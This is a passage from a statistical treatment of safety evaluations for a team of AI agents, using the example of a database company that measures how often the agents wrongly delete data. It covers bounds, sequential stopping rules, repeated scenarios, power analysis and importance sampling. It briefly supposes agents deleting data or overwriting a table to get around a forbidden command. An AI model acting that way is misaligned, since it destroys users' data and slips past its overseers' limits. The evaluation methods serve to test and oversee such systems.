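When no rollout fails, $\hat p$ and its standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, as if the test had proved that failure is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions. A rule that ends an evaluation once the interval is narrow enough also fails here, because if the first few rollouts all pass, the interval has zero width and the evaluation ends too early.

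The textbook interval is little better with one failure. For one failure in 30,000 rollouts, it runs from below zero to 0.99 in 10,000, just inside the company's limit, while the exact one-sided upper bound is 1.6 in 10,000. A company that relied on the textbook interval would accept a team with zero or one failure, so a team whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 20% chance of being accepted.

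The interval's coverage changes erratically with the number of trials. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The extra trial moves the upper end of the interval for one observed failure from just above 0.5% to just below it, so every sample with exactly one failure now gives an interval that misses the true rate. The usual advice to run enough trials to expect at least five or ten failures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

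Brown and colleagues also criticise the Clopper-Pearson interval as "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. They and Bowyer and colleagues prefer other intervals, such as Wilson's. These suit benchmark scores, where it is enough for an interval to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, but a company certifying a limit needs a guarantee at that limit. With no failures in $n$ rollouts, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about $2.71/n$. A team of agents with that failure rate would have no failures in $n$ rollouts 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

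### Adding prior assumptions

If an evaluator repeated the method over many evaluations, about 95% of its 95% confidence bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this team's rate lies below its bound. To calculate that probability, the evaluator needs a *prior*, a distribution that represents what they believed about the rate before the test.

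The convenient choice is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The chance of $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, so multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

The prior therefore counts roughly as $a$ earlier failures in $a+b$ earlier rollouts. Its effect at zero failures is large, as these results for 29,956 clean rollouts show:

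| Prior | 95% upper value, per 10,000 | Clean rollouts needed for 95% belief below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0 | about 30,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.64 | about 19,200 |
| One failure in 10,000, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.75 | about 20,000 |
| Three failures in 10,000, Beta(3, 9,997) | 1.6 | about 53,000 |

Statisticians call both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior uninformative, but choosing between them changes the company's bill by about $21,500. After 11 failures, the choice would change the average estimate by only about 4%.

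Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the prior in a medical example, where none of 167 patients had reacted badly to a new drug. A uniform prior gave an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate, and a prior based on the known risk of the old drug gave 0.11%. They argue for using real prior knowledge, partly because the standard uninformative priors give half their weight to rates above 50%, which are implausible for a drug. This is a good argument when the person choosing the prior also bears the risk. But a developer who wants approval has a reason to prefer an optimistic prior, so it should fix the prior before the test and also publish the result under at least one pessimistic alternative.

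Kaur avoids a full prior by measuring how strongly a clean test favours one rate over another. The chance of 29,956 clean rollouts is 5% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 22% at 1 in 20,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the worse one an 18% probability. If deploying the worse team would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's formula requires 92,097 clean rollouts, about three times as many as the 95% bound.

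### Stopping early or carrying on

All the fixed-sample bounds above assume that the evaluator chose the number of rollouts and the pass rule in advance. Suppose the company plans to pass a team after 29,956 clean rollouts, but one rollout fails. It could run another 17,500, since one failure in about 47,400 also gives a bound of 1 in 10,000. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing a team whose failure rate equals the tolerated rate, but allowing both raises that chance to 7.6%. If the company would also extend the test after a second and third failure, the chance rises to 10.8%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of dangerous capabilities in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. A rule chosen after seeing results, or one that may also certify a team after a failure, needs its own calibration.

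Testing the data more often as they come in raises the chance of a false positive. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated flips of a fair coin, applied an ordinary 5% test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips, and stopped if a test found a bias. The tests wrongly found one in 16.5% of the simulations.

Restarting the count after each failure is just as misleading. If the company rewords a prompt each time but the failure rate stays the same, a team at the tolerated rate will still eventually produce 29,956 clean rollouts in a row, after an average of 190,000 rollouts in total. Testing many versions and deploying whichever one passes creates a similar problem, for which Vincent and colleagues require a correction. With ten versions, all at the tolerated rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% by ten brings that chance back to at most 5%, but each version then needs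 about 53,000 clean rollouts.

Watching the results does no harm if there is still only one way to pass. Under the zero-failure plan, the company can reject the team at the first deletion and save the rest of the money. Testing a team that fails once in 1,000 rollouts would then cost about $2,000.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) answers that a Bayesian posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. This is correct, but it doesn't protect the company from the 10.8% error. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of a safe rate reaches 95% at almost exactly the same counts as the exact bound. The Bayesian 5% is an average over all the teams possible under the prior, while the 10.8% applies to a team at the tolerated rate.

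### A stopping rule that stays valid

A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. Let $p_0$ be the tolerated rate, 1 in 10,000, and let $p_1$ be a rate at which the team should pass, say 1 in 50,000. After $n$ rollouts with $k$ failures, the evaluator computes how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does:

$$E = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

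$E$ starts at 1. Each clean rollout multiplies it by about 1.00008, and each failure divides it by 5. If the true failure rate is $p_0$, the expected value of $E$ stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the rate is higher, the expected value falls. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. Ville's inequality generalizes this result, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses it to decide when a model can stop reasoning. The company can therefore check $E$ after every rollout and accept the team as soon as $E$ reaches 20, and a team at or above the tolerated rate will pass at most 5% of the time.

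The company can also reject the team when $E$ falls to 0.1. By the same argument in reverse, a team at 1 in 50,000 has at most a 10% chance of rejection. The whole rule fits in a table:

| Failures so far | Accept when total rollouts reach | Reject if the latest failure came by rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,445 | – |
| 1 | 57,563 | never |
| 2 | 77,680 | 11,454 |
| 3 | 97,798 | 31,572 |
| 4 | 117,916 | 51,690 |

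If the first failure comes at rollout 5,000 and no second one follows, the company accepts the team at rollout 57,563. If a second failure comes at rollout 9,000, the company rejects the team at that point.

With no failures, the sequential rule takes 7,489 more rollouts than the fixed plan. These cost about $15,000, but the rule lets the company continue testing after a failure. A fixed plan with the same 90% chance of passing a team that fails once in 50,000 rollouts needs about 77,500 rollouts every time. The sequential rule takes at most about 63,000 on average for such a team, and it rejects a team that fails once in 1,000 rollouts after about 2,000. A team that fails about once in 20,000 rollouts could keep the test running much longer, because the effects of its failures and clean rollouts on $E$ nearly cancel out. The company should set a maximum number of rollouts and treat a test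 that reaches it as not passed. This preserves the 5% guarantee.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to detect when an agent's success rate has dropped. Its proof matches a high ratio with the hypothesis that a high ratio is evidence against, so anyone who copies the formulas should check which hypothesis each boundary supports. The evaluator must fix $p_1$ before the test. In simulations for *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), continuous monitoring with a fixed alternative gave 4.2% false rejections, and replacing the alternative with the rate that best fitted the data so far raised this to 22.5%.

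An evaluator who wants a running bound, and not only a verdict, can use a *confidence sequence*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of confidence sets that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the evaluator may stop at any of them. Applying the ratio above to every possible limit, with $p_1$ always a fifth of $p_0$, gives an upper bound of about

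$$\frac{3.74 + 2.01\,k}{n}$$

at every $n$. The numerators for zero to three failures are 3.74, 5.76, 7.77 and 9.78, compared with 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75 for a fixed sample.

Some valid confidence sequences are too wide to be useful for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose width depends on the number of samples but not on the failure rate. After 30,000 clean rollouts, its upper bound would still be about 1%, a hundred times the company's limit of 1 in 10,000. Reaching that limit would take about 350 million clean rollouts.

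## Repeating scenarios and comparing two systems

Suppose the database company draws 300 maintenance requests at random from its log, runs each one 100 times and sees no deletions. If the 30,000 rollouts were independent, they would bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But repeats of one request tend to pass or fail together, since most requests are harmless and a few are dangerous. If the 300 include no dangerous requests, all 30,000 rollouts will be clean, however often the team deletes data on other requests.

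### The design effect

Let $P_i$ be the failure probability of scenario $i$. Two repeats of the same scenario share that probability, so their outcomes have covariance $\operatorname{Var}(P)$. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of outcome variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The average of $m$ repeats of one scenario then has variance

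$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big[m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The first term adds up the variances of the $m$ repeats, and the second adds the covariances between them. The mean of $m$ independent rollouts would have a variance of $p(1-p)/m$, so repeating scenarios multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the *design effect*. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent rollouts that would give the same variance.

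With $\rho = 0.05$ and 100 repeats, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The company's 30,000 rollouts are worth about 5,040 independent ones, and the zero-failure bound rises from 1 to about 6 in 10,000. Other values of $\rho$ give very different results for the same 30,000 rollouts:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Zero-failure bound, per 10,000 |
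|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 15,100 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 5,040 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 15.85 | 1,890 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

For a rare failure, $\rho$ is close to the probability that another repeat of a scenario fails, given that one rollout of it has failed. The exact probability is $\mathbb{E}[P^2]/p = p + \rho(1-p)$. If all the deletions came from requests like the red team's, which fails 15% of the time, $\rho$ would be about 0.15. If instead every request within a type were equally risky, $\rho$ would be only about 0.001, even though the failure rates of routine upkeep and bulk clean-ups differ by a factor of 160. Repeats are therefore wasteful mainly when a few specific requests fail often.

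More repeats can't make up for this, because the effective sample size from one item can never exceed $1/\rho$ (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). At $\rho = 0.05$, the limit is 20 effective rollouts per scenario, or 6,000 across all 300. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from a model judge. On one benchmark in that study, ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

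### When no rollout fails

The company cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because the estimate divides the variance between scenarios by the total variance, and both are zero. Using a value measured for another outcome, such as whether the team completes its tasks, is a guess, because $\rho$ depends on which event the evaluator counts.

We can bound the failure rate without knowing $\rho$ by treating each scenario as one observation. Suppose a share $d$ of all scenarios is dangerous, and unlimited repeats would expose every dangerous scenario in the sample. The chance that 300 randomly drawn scenarios include none is $(1-d)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $d$ is 0.99%. If the company finds none, up to 1% of scenarios could therefore still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. If those scenarios failed 15% of the time, the overall rate would be 15 in 10,000, and if they always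 failed, it would be 100 in 10,000. The vote on hazard codes in Tunctürk and colleagues has the same weakness, because they tested it on only a handful of chemicals. If engineers write the 300 requests themselves instead of drawing them at random, the 1% figure has no basis.

After a failure, the company can get a first estimate of $\rho$ for only $200 by rerunning the failed request 100 times and taking the share of reruns that fail. It should leave these reruns out of the main count because it chose the request for having failed.

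### Intraclass correlations of real agents

Published intraclass correlations for agents concern ordinary task success, and they are high. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran most of its agents 64 times on each question, reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. One agent, built on GPT-4o, answered 22.7% of the 53 easiest GAIA questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.56. If its 3,392 runs had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about ±1.4 percentage points. The reported interval is ±8.7 points, about what 93 independent runs would give.

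Their estimates of the correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. On the hardest level, the estimate for the GPT-4o agent fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Their formula alone would cause a fall like this, because with few runs it counts some of the run-to-run noise as a difference between questions.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts that noise and finds that two or three runs per problem give a usable estimate. The study tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each, and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Treating all runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the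 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. However, the models gave single answers at a low temperature, and agents that take many steps may vary more.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 to 0.46, but for differences between configurations of an agent rather than between scenarios. About half of the score variance came from rerunning the same configuration, and the paper recommends about five runs per configuration. With a correlation of 0.46, averaging five runs raises the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations to 81%. That is enough to rank configurations by average score, but it doesn't show how many scenarios a test of rare deletions needs.

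None of these studies measured $\rho$ for a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000. An agent might fail the same difficult tasks every time and still delete data almost at random. If so, repeating scenarios would make the company's estimate only slightly less precise.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

For a fixed number of rollouts, it is best to run as many different scenarios as possible, once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

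Set-up costs change the answer. If preparing a scenario costs $c_s$ and each rollout costs $c_r$, a budget $B$ pays for $B/(c_s + m c_r)$ scenarios with $m$ repeats each. The variance of the estimated rate is then proportional to

$$(c_s + m c_r)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}.$$

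Zhou and colleagues use this rule in slightly different notation. If the company can replay logged requests at almost no set-up cost, it should run each one once. But suppose an engineer has to build a matching test database for every scenario, at 50 dollars per scenario, and each rollout costs 2 dollars. With $\rho = 0.05$, the best number of repeats is about 22. A budget of 60,000 dollars then covers 638 scenarios and about 14,000 rollouts, with an effective sample size of about 6,850. With the same budget, the effective sample size would be about 1,150 with one rollout per scenario and about 4,030 with 100.

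The exact number of repeats matters little. Ten repeats would reduce the effective sample size by only about 14%, and 40 would reduce it by about 9%. A few repeats are worth having in any case, because $\rho$ can't be estimated from a single run per scenario. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore sets aside part of a fixed budget for repeats, and chooses all tasks and runs before any outcomes are known.

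### Which scenarios deserve deeper sampling

To estimate the overall failure rate, the company can run more rollouts of the scenario types whose outcomes vary most. Neyman allocation, the classical rule, makes each type's number of rollouts proportional to $w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, where $w_k$ is the type's share of the real work and $p_k$ is its failure rate. With the rates from the ordinary month described earlier, 34% of rollouts would go to bulk clean-ups, which make up 5% of the work. The company would then weight each type's rate by its real share to get the overall rate. It would need about a third as many rollouts as with proportional sampling for the same precision.

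The rule requires knowing the failure rates in advance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs a small pilot on every task and uses the results to allocate the remaining runs. If deletions are rare, the pilot would probably find none on any task. The company could instead guess the rates from blocked deletions or red-team results. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every type gets some rollouts.

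However, pooling pilot and follow-up results can bias the estimate. Suppose each scenario gets one rollout, and nine more only if that one fails. A scenario with failure probability $p$ then has an expected pooled estimate of $p(1+9p)/10$, about a tenth of its true rate when $p$ is small. The follow-up rollouts dilute the initial failures, but nothing corrects a scenario that passes by luck. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* avoids this bias by fixing the relative weight of the two stages beforehand.

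Finding dangerous scenarios calls for a different allocation. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the five-run test, 790 produced at least one in the larger test.

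They then trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict which clean-looking prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of the later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, compared with an expected 10% for a random selection. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well. Some of the failures may be judging errors, since the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses. If its errors were independent, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 14% of harmless prompts at least once over the 150 attempts per prompt.

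*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) also considers the harm a failure would cause, along with past outcomes, when choosing each new trial, and it measures discoveries per dollar. A company looking for faults to repair could use either method. Neither gives the overall failure rate, because both run the most trials on the scenarios that looked most dangerous.

### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose an engineer rewrites the planner's prompt, hoping to halve the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power.

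With $n$ independent rollouts of each version, the difference between the two estimated rates has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the gap to do so 80% of the time, the true difference must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.00015}{0.00005^2} \approx 471{,}000$$

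rollouts per version. At the company's prices, the comparison costs about 1.9 million dollars.

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes enough runs to expect about 47 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one, whatever the original rate. For an original harm rate of 1%, Kaur gives about 4,670 prompts per model. By the same formula, a test suite of 520 prompts would detect that halving only about 15% of the time.

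Larger improvements are easier to detect but still take many rollouts. Detecting a tenfold reduction from 1 in 10,000 takes about 107,000 rollouts per version, and detecting complete elimination takes about 78,000. With 30,000 rollouts of each version, the company would expect three deletions from the old one. Even if the new version never failed, the company couldn't tell the two apart, because three deletions would all come from the same version a quarter of the time if the versions were equally good.

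When failures are rare, "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two systems fail at the same rate. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports the *minimum detectable effect* alongside its tests, which is the smallest true difference that the design would detect with 80% power. This is far more informative than power calculated afterwards from the observed difference, which adds nothing to the p-value.

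### Pairing on scenarios

Running both versions on the same scenarios removes some of the noise, because a difficult scenario counts against both. The variance of the difference becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(F_1 - F_2) = \operatorname{Var}(F_1) + \operatorname{Var}(F_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(F_1, F_2).$$

How much this saves depends on the number of repeats. If $\rho$ is 0.05 for the old version and the new prompt halves the failure probability of every scenario, the company needs:

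| Design | Rollouts per version for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Different scenarios, one rollout each | 471,000 |
| Same scenarios, one rollout each | 455,000 |
| Different scenarios, 100 rollouts each | 2.4 million |
| Same scenarios, 100 rollouts each | 844,000 |

With one rollout per scenario, running both systems on the same scenarios reduces the number of rollouts needed by only about 3%, because two systems that rarely fail will seldom fail on the same scenario. With 100 rollouts per scenario, the reduction is nearly two thirds, but running more scenarios once each is still more efficient unless scenarios take a lot of work to set up.

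The analysis has to account for the pairing. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the pairs in which one version failed and the other didn't. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed in such a pair. Six of these pairs that all favour the new version give a two-sided p-value of 3%, while five give 6%. If scenarios are repeated, the analysis should resample whole scenarios rather than individual runs.

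Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used this approach in a comparison similar to the database company's. For every combination of model and domain, they ran a single agent and a three-agent team on the same 50 customer-service tasks, three times each, and computed intervals by resampling whole tasks. The team completed fewer tasks on average and showed no measurable reduction in wrongful database writes. With only 50 tasks in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a change in the rate of very rare wrongful writes.

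### Sharing random numbers

The two versions can also share random numbers. In the best case, every rollout that fails under the new prompt also fails under the old one. The company would then need about 157,000 pairs, a third of the number needed without pairing.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models with a common vocabulary. At each step, the software gives every possible token a random number, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the highest total. Two models that use the same random numbers and have similar probabilities will usually pick the same token. On one set of multiple-choice questions, comparing two sizes of Llama with shared random numbers took 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different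 ones.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found that pairing seeds greatly reduced variance in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning algorithm set the taxes. Outcomes with and without a basic income had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 across shared seeds. If the two versions have equal variance and a correlation of $c$, $r$ paired runs estimate the difference between them as precisely as $r/(1-c)$ independent runs, so a correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to ten times as many runs. Pairing has no benefit if $c$ is zero and makes the comparison less precise if $c$ is negative.

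Language agents are unlikely to keep such high correlations over a long rollout. If a rollout draws all its random numbers from one stream, one extra draw shifts all the later ones, as described earlier. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show this effect in a simulated epidemic, where adding a placebo vaccine can change who falls ill. They avoid it by computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as a contact between two particular people on a particular day. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that matching random numbers to events removes this noise from comparisons of disease simulations.

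For a team of agents, the same remedy is to give each agent and turn a separate random stream. But once the planner has written "archive" in one rollout and "remove" in the other, the worker's third turn is no longer the same event in both. The worker reads a different instruction, so its token probabilities change, and it may do something unrelated even with the same random numbers. Rollouts often diverge early, as they did with Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran a documentation assistant ten times on each of 739 questions and traced where pairs of runs with different answers first diverged. In 20% of those pairs, the two runs issued different numbers of parallel searches at the first retrieval step.

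In Yang and Shi's experiments, the hosted services ignored the seeds, so those comparisons shared tasks but not random numbers.

Pairing works much better when the change comes late in a rollout. If the company changes only the reviewer's prompt, it can run the planner and workers once, save the state of the database, and give the same work to both versions of the reviewer. The two rollouts are then identical up to the review.

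### Testing many failure types

A new version might delete data less often but leak more passwords or lock more users out. If the company tests 20 independent failure types at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, as was done earlier for ten versions, so each of the 20 tests must reach the 0.25% level. Detecting a halving from 1 in 10,000 then takes about 896,000 rollouts per version instead of 471,000. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't small enough. Bounding the rates of 20 failure types below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, takes about 59,900 rollouts with no failures. That is twice as many as bounding one type,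 because the same rollouts can be used for all 20.

The evaluator has to choose the set of tests before seeing the results. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines whether a way of making models cheaper to run also makes them less safe, used an exact McNemar test with Holm's correction. It fixed the set of tests only after the first two models had run, so it also reported the five later models separately. For another set of prompts, it fixed the analysis before generating any responses. It also tested for equivalence, treating changes of up to 3 percentage points as negligible. That margin may be reasonable for common harmful answers, but it is 300 times the failure rate the database company tolerates.

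### More frequent proxy outcomes

A *proxy outcome* is a more common event that the evaluator measures in place of the rare one. For example, the evaluator can measure deletion attempts instead of deletions. If permissions block nine in ten attempts, attempts are ten times as common as deletions. Detecting a halving of the attempt rate then takes about 47,000 rollouts per version, a tenth of the number needed to detect a halving of the deletion rate.

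*AgentAssay* reduces the record of each run to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers that describe features such as tool use and depth of reasoning. In its experiments, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while comparing pass-or-fail results detected none. But a new prompt can change which tools an agent uses without making it more or less dangerous. A changed fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether deletions have become more common.

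Kaur takes the relevant condition from medicine, where a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. For the database team, the deletion rate is

$$p = a\,h + b,$$

where $a$ is the rate of attempts, $h$ is the share of attempts that get past the permissions, and $b$ is the rate of deletions that involve no recognisable attempt, such as those caused by a retention rule. Halving $a$ halves $p$ only if $h$ stays the same and $b$ is negligible. If half of all deletions came through retention rules, halving the attempts would reduce deletions by only a quarter. If the new prompt made agents attempt deletions half as often but twice as likely to use a command that the permissions don't cover, the deletion rate wouldn't change at all.

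The second problem is more likely when engineers use the proxy as a target. A prompt that forbids one deletion command will reduce attempts to use it, but may lead the agents to overwrite the table instead. The company can check $h$ by comparing which commands the two versions use and testing those commands against the permissions. It can't check $b$ this way, because $b$ covers the routes that nobody has thought to log. The company could reasonably count blocked deletions to choose between two prompts, then count real deletions to test the chosen version against its limit.

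## Importance sampling: making failures frequent and correcting for it

The company can use importance sampling to make the deletions themselves more common during testing, instead of counting a more common proxy. The evaluator alters the team so that it fails more often, runs it in a test environment, and corrects for the alteration by counting each failure as only a fraction of one.

If the alteration makes every deletion exactly 1,000 times as likely, each one counts as a thousandth. A team that really fails once in 10,000 rollouts would fail in 10% of the altered ones. In 500 altered rollouts, which cost $1,000, the company would expect 50 deletions, giving an estimate of

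$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001.$$

The relative error would be about 13%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 555,000 rollouts, costing $1.1 million, to match it. But real alterations don't make all deletions more likely by the same factor, which causes most of the difficulties below.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let $\pi(r)$ be the probability that the real team produces rollout $r$, and $\pi'(r)$ the probability that the altered team does. The second distribution is the *proposal distribution*, and the ratio $w(r)=\pi(r)/\pi'(r)$ is the *importance weight*. The evaluator runs the altered team $n$ times and computes

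$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(r_i)\,F(r_i).$$

Each term has the expected value

$$\sum_r \pi'(r)\,\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi'(r)}\,F(r) = \sum_r \pi(r)\,F(r) = p,$$

so the estimate is right on average for any alteration, provided that the altered team can still produce every failing rollout that the real team can. If $\pi'(r)$ is zero for some kind of failure, that kind never appears in the test, and no weight can make up for it.

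How precise the estimate is depends on the alteration. Let $p'$ be the altered team's failure rate, and let $V$ be the variance of the weights among failed rollouts, divided by the square of their mean. In this notation, Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-p'}{p'} + \frac{V}{p'}\right].$$

The first part comes from a shortage of failures and the second from unequal weights. In the example above, $p'$ is 0.1 and $V$ is zero. If $V$ were 3, the relative error would rise from 13% to 28%.

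Both parts vanish for the ideal proposal, $\pi^*(r) = \pi(r)F(r)/p$. Under it, every rollout fails, and the different kinds of failure keep their real proportions. The weight is always $p$, so a single rollout would give $p$ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but a practical proposal should try to approximate it. An altered team that always deletes data in the same crude way is a poor proposal, even though it fails every time, because its failures don't match the real proportions.

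### Weights for a team of agents

The probability of a whole rollout is a product of many conditional probabilities. Let $s$ be the scenario, $y_t$ a token that an agent writes after reading the text $c_t$, and $o_k$ a tool reply or timeout that follows the history $h_k$. Then

$$\pi(r) = \Pr(s)\;\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid c_t)\;\prod_k \Pr(o_k \mid h_k).$$

Suppose the evaluator alters only the planner. The factors for the scenario, the tool replies and the other agents' tokens are the same for the real and the altered team, so they cancel. With $A$ for the set of tokens that altered agents wrote, the weight is

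$$w(r) = \prod_{t \in A} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi'(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

The workers will behave differently in the altered rollouts because they read different instructions. But given the same instruction, they are exactly as likely to issue any particular command as before. The probability that a database query times out also cancels, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it either.

For example, suppose the real planner writes "remove" with a probability of 2% and the altered planner with 40%, which gives a factor of 0.05. A later word has a probability of 90% under the real planner and 60% under the altered one, which gives 1.5. If the two planners give every other word in the rollout the same probability, the weight is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, and a deletion in that rollout counts as 0.075 of a failure.

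The cancellation fails if the alteration affects the environment other than through the planner's messages. For example, an altered planner that runs more slowly might cause extra timeouts even when it sends the same messages. The evaluator would then have to slow the real planner to the same speed or simulate the delays.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, gives the same kind of formula for a conversation with a simulated user, where the probabilities of the user's turns cancel, but its experiments cover only single replies.

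To compute the weight, the evaluator must run an altered version of an agent, then find the probability of each token it wrote under both the altered and original versions, given the same preceding text. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with an open model. Most closed services return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but don't let customers alter the model or get the probability that the original would write a given passage. Many services also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and the weight must include those tokens too.

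The factors for unaltered agents cancel, so the company needs this access only for the agents it alters. It could alter an open-model planner while the workers and the reviewer run on a closed service. If every agent runs on a closed service, the company can instead change the mixture of scenarios or use splitting. Liu and colleagues, for instance, sample only from the original model.

### How the weights collapse

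The weight has one factor for each altered token, so small differences multiply. Its logarithm is a sum of many small terms, which is often roughly normal. If the log-weights have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[w] = e^{m+\sigma^2/2}$ and $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{2m+2\sigma^2}$. The standard formula for the effective sample size of $n$ weighted rollouts then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = n\,e^{-\sigma^2}.$$

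This is a special case of the link that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes between the effective sample size and the chi-square divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

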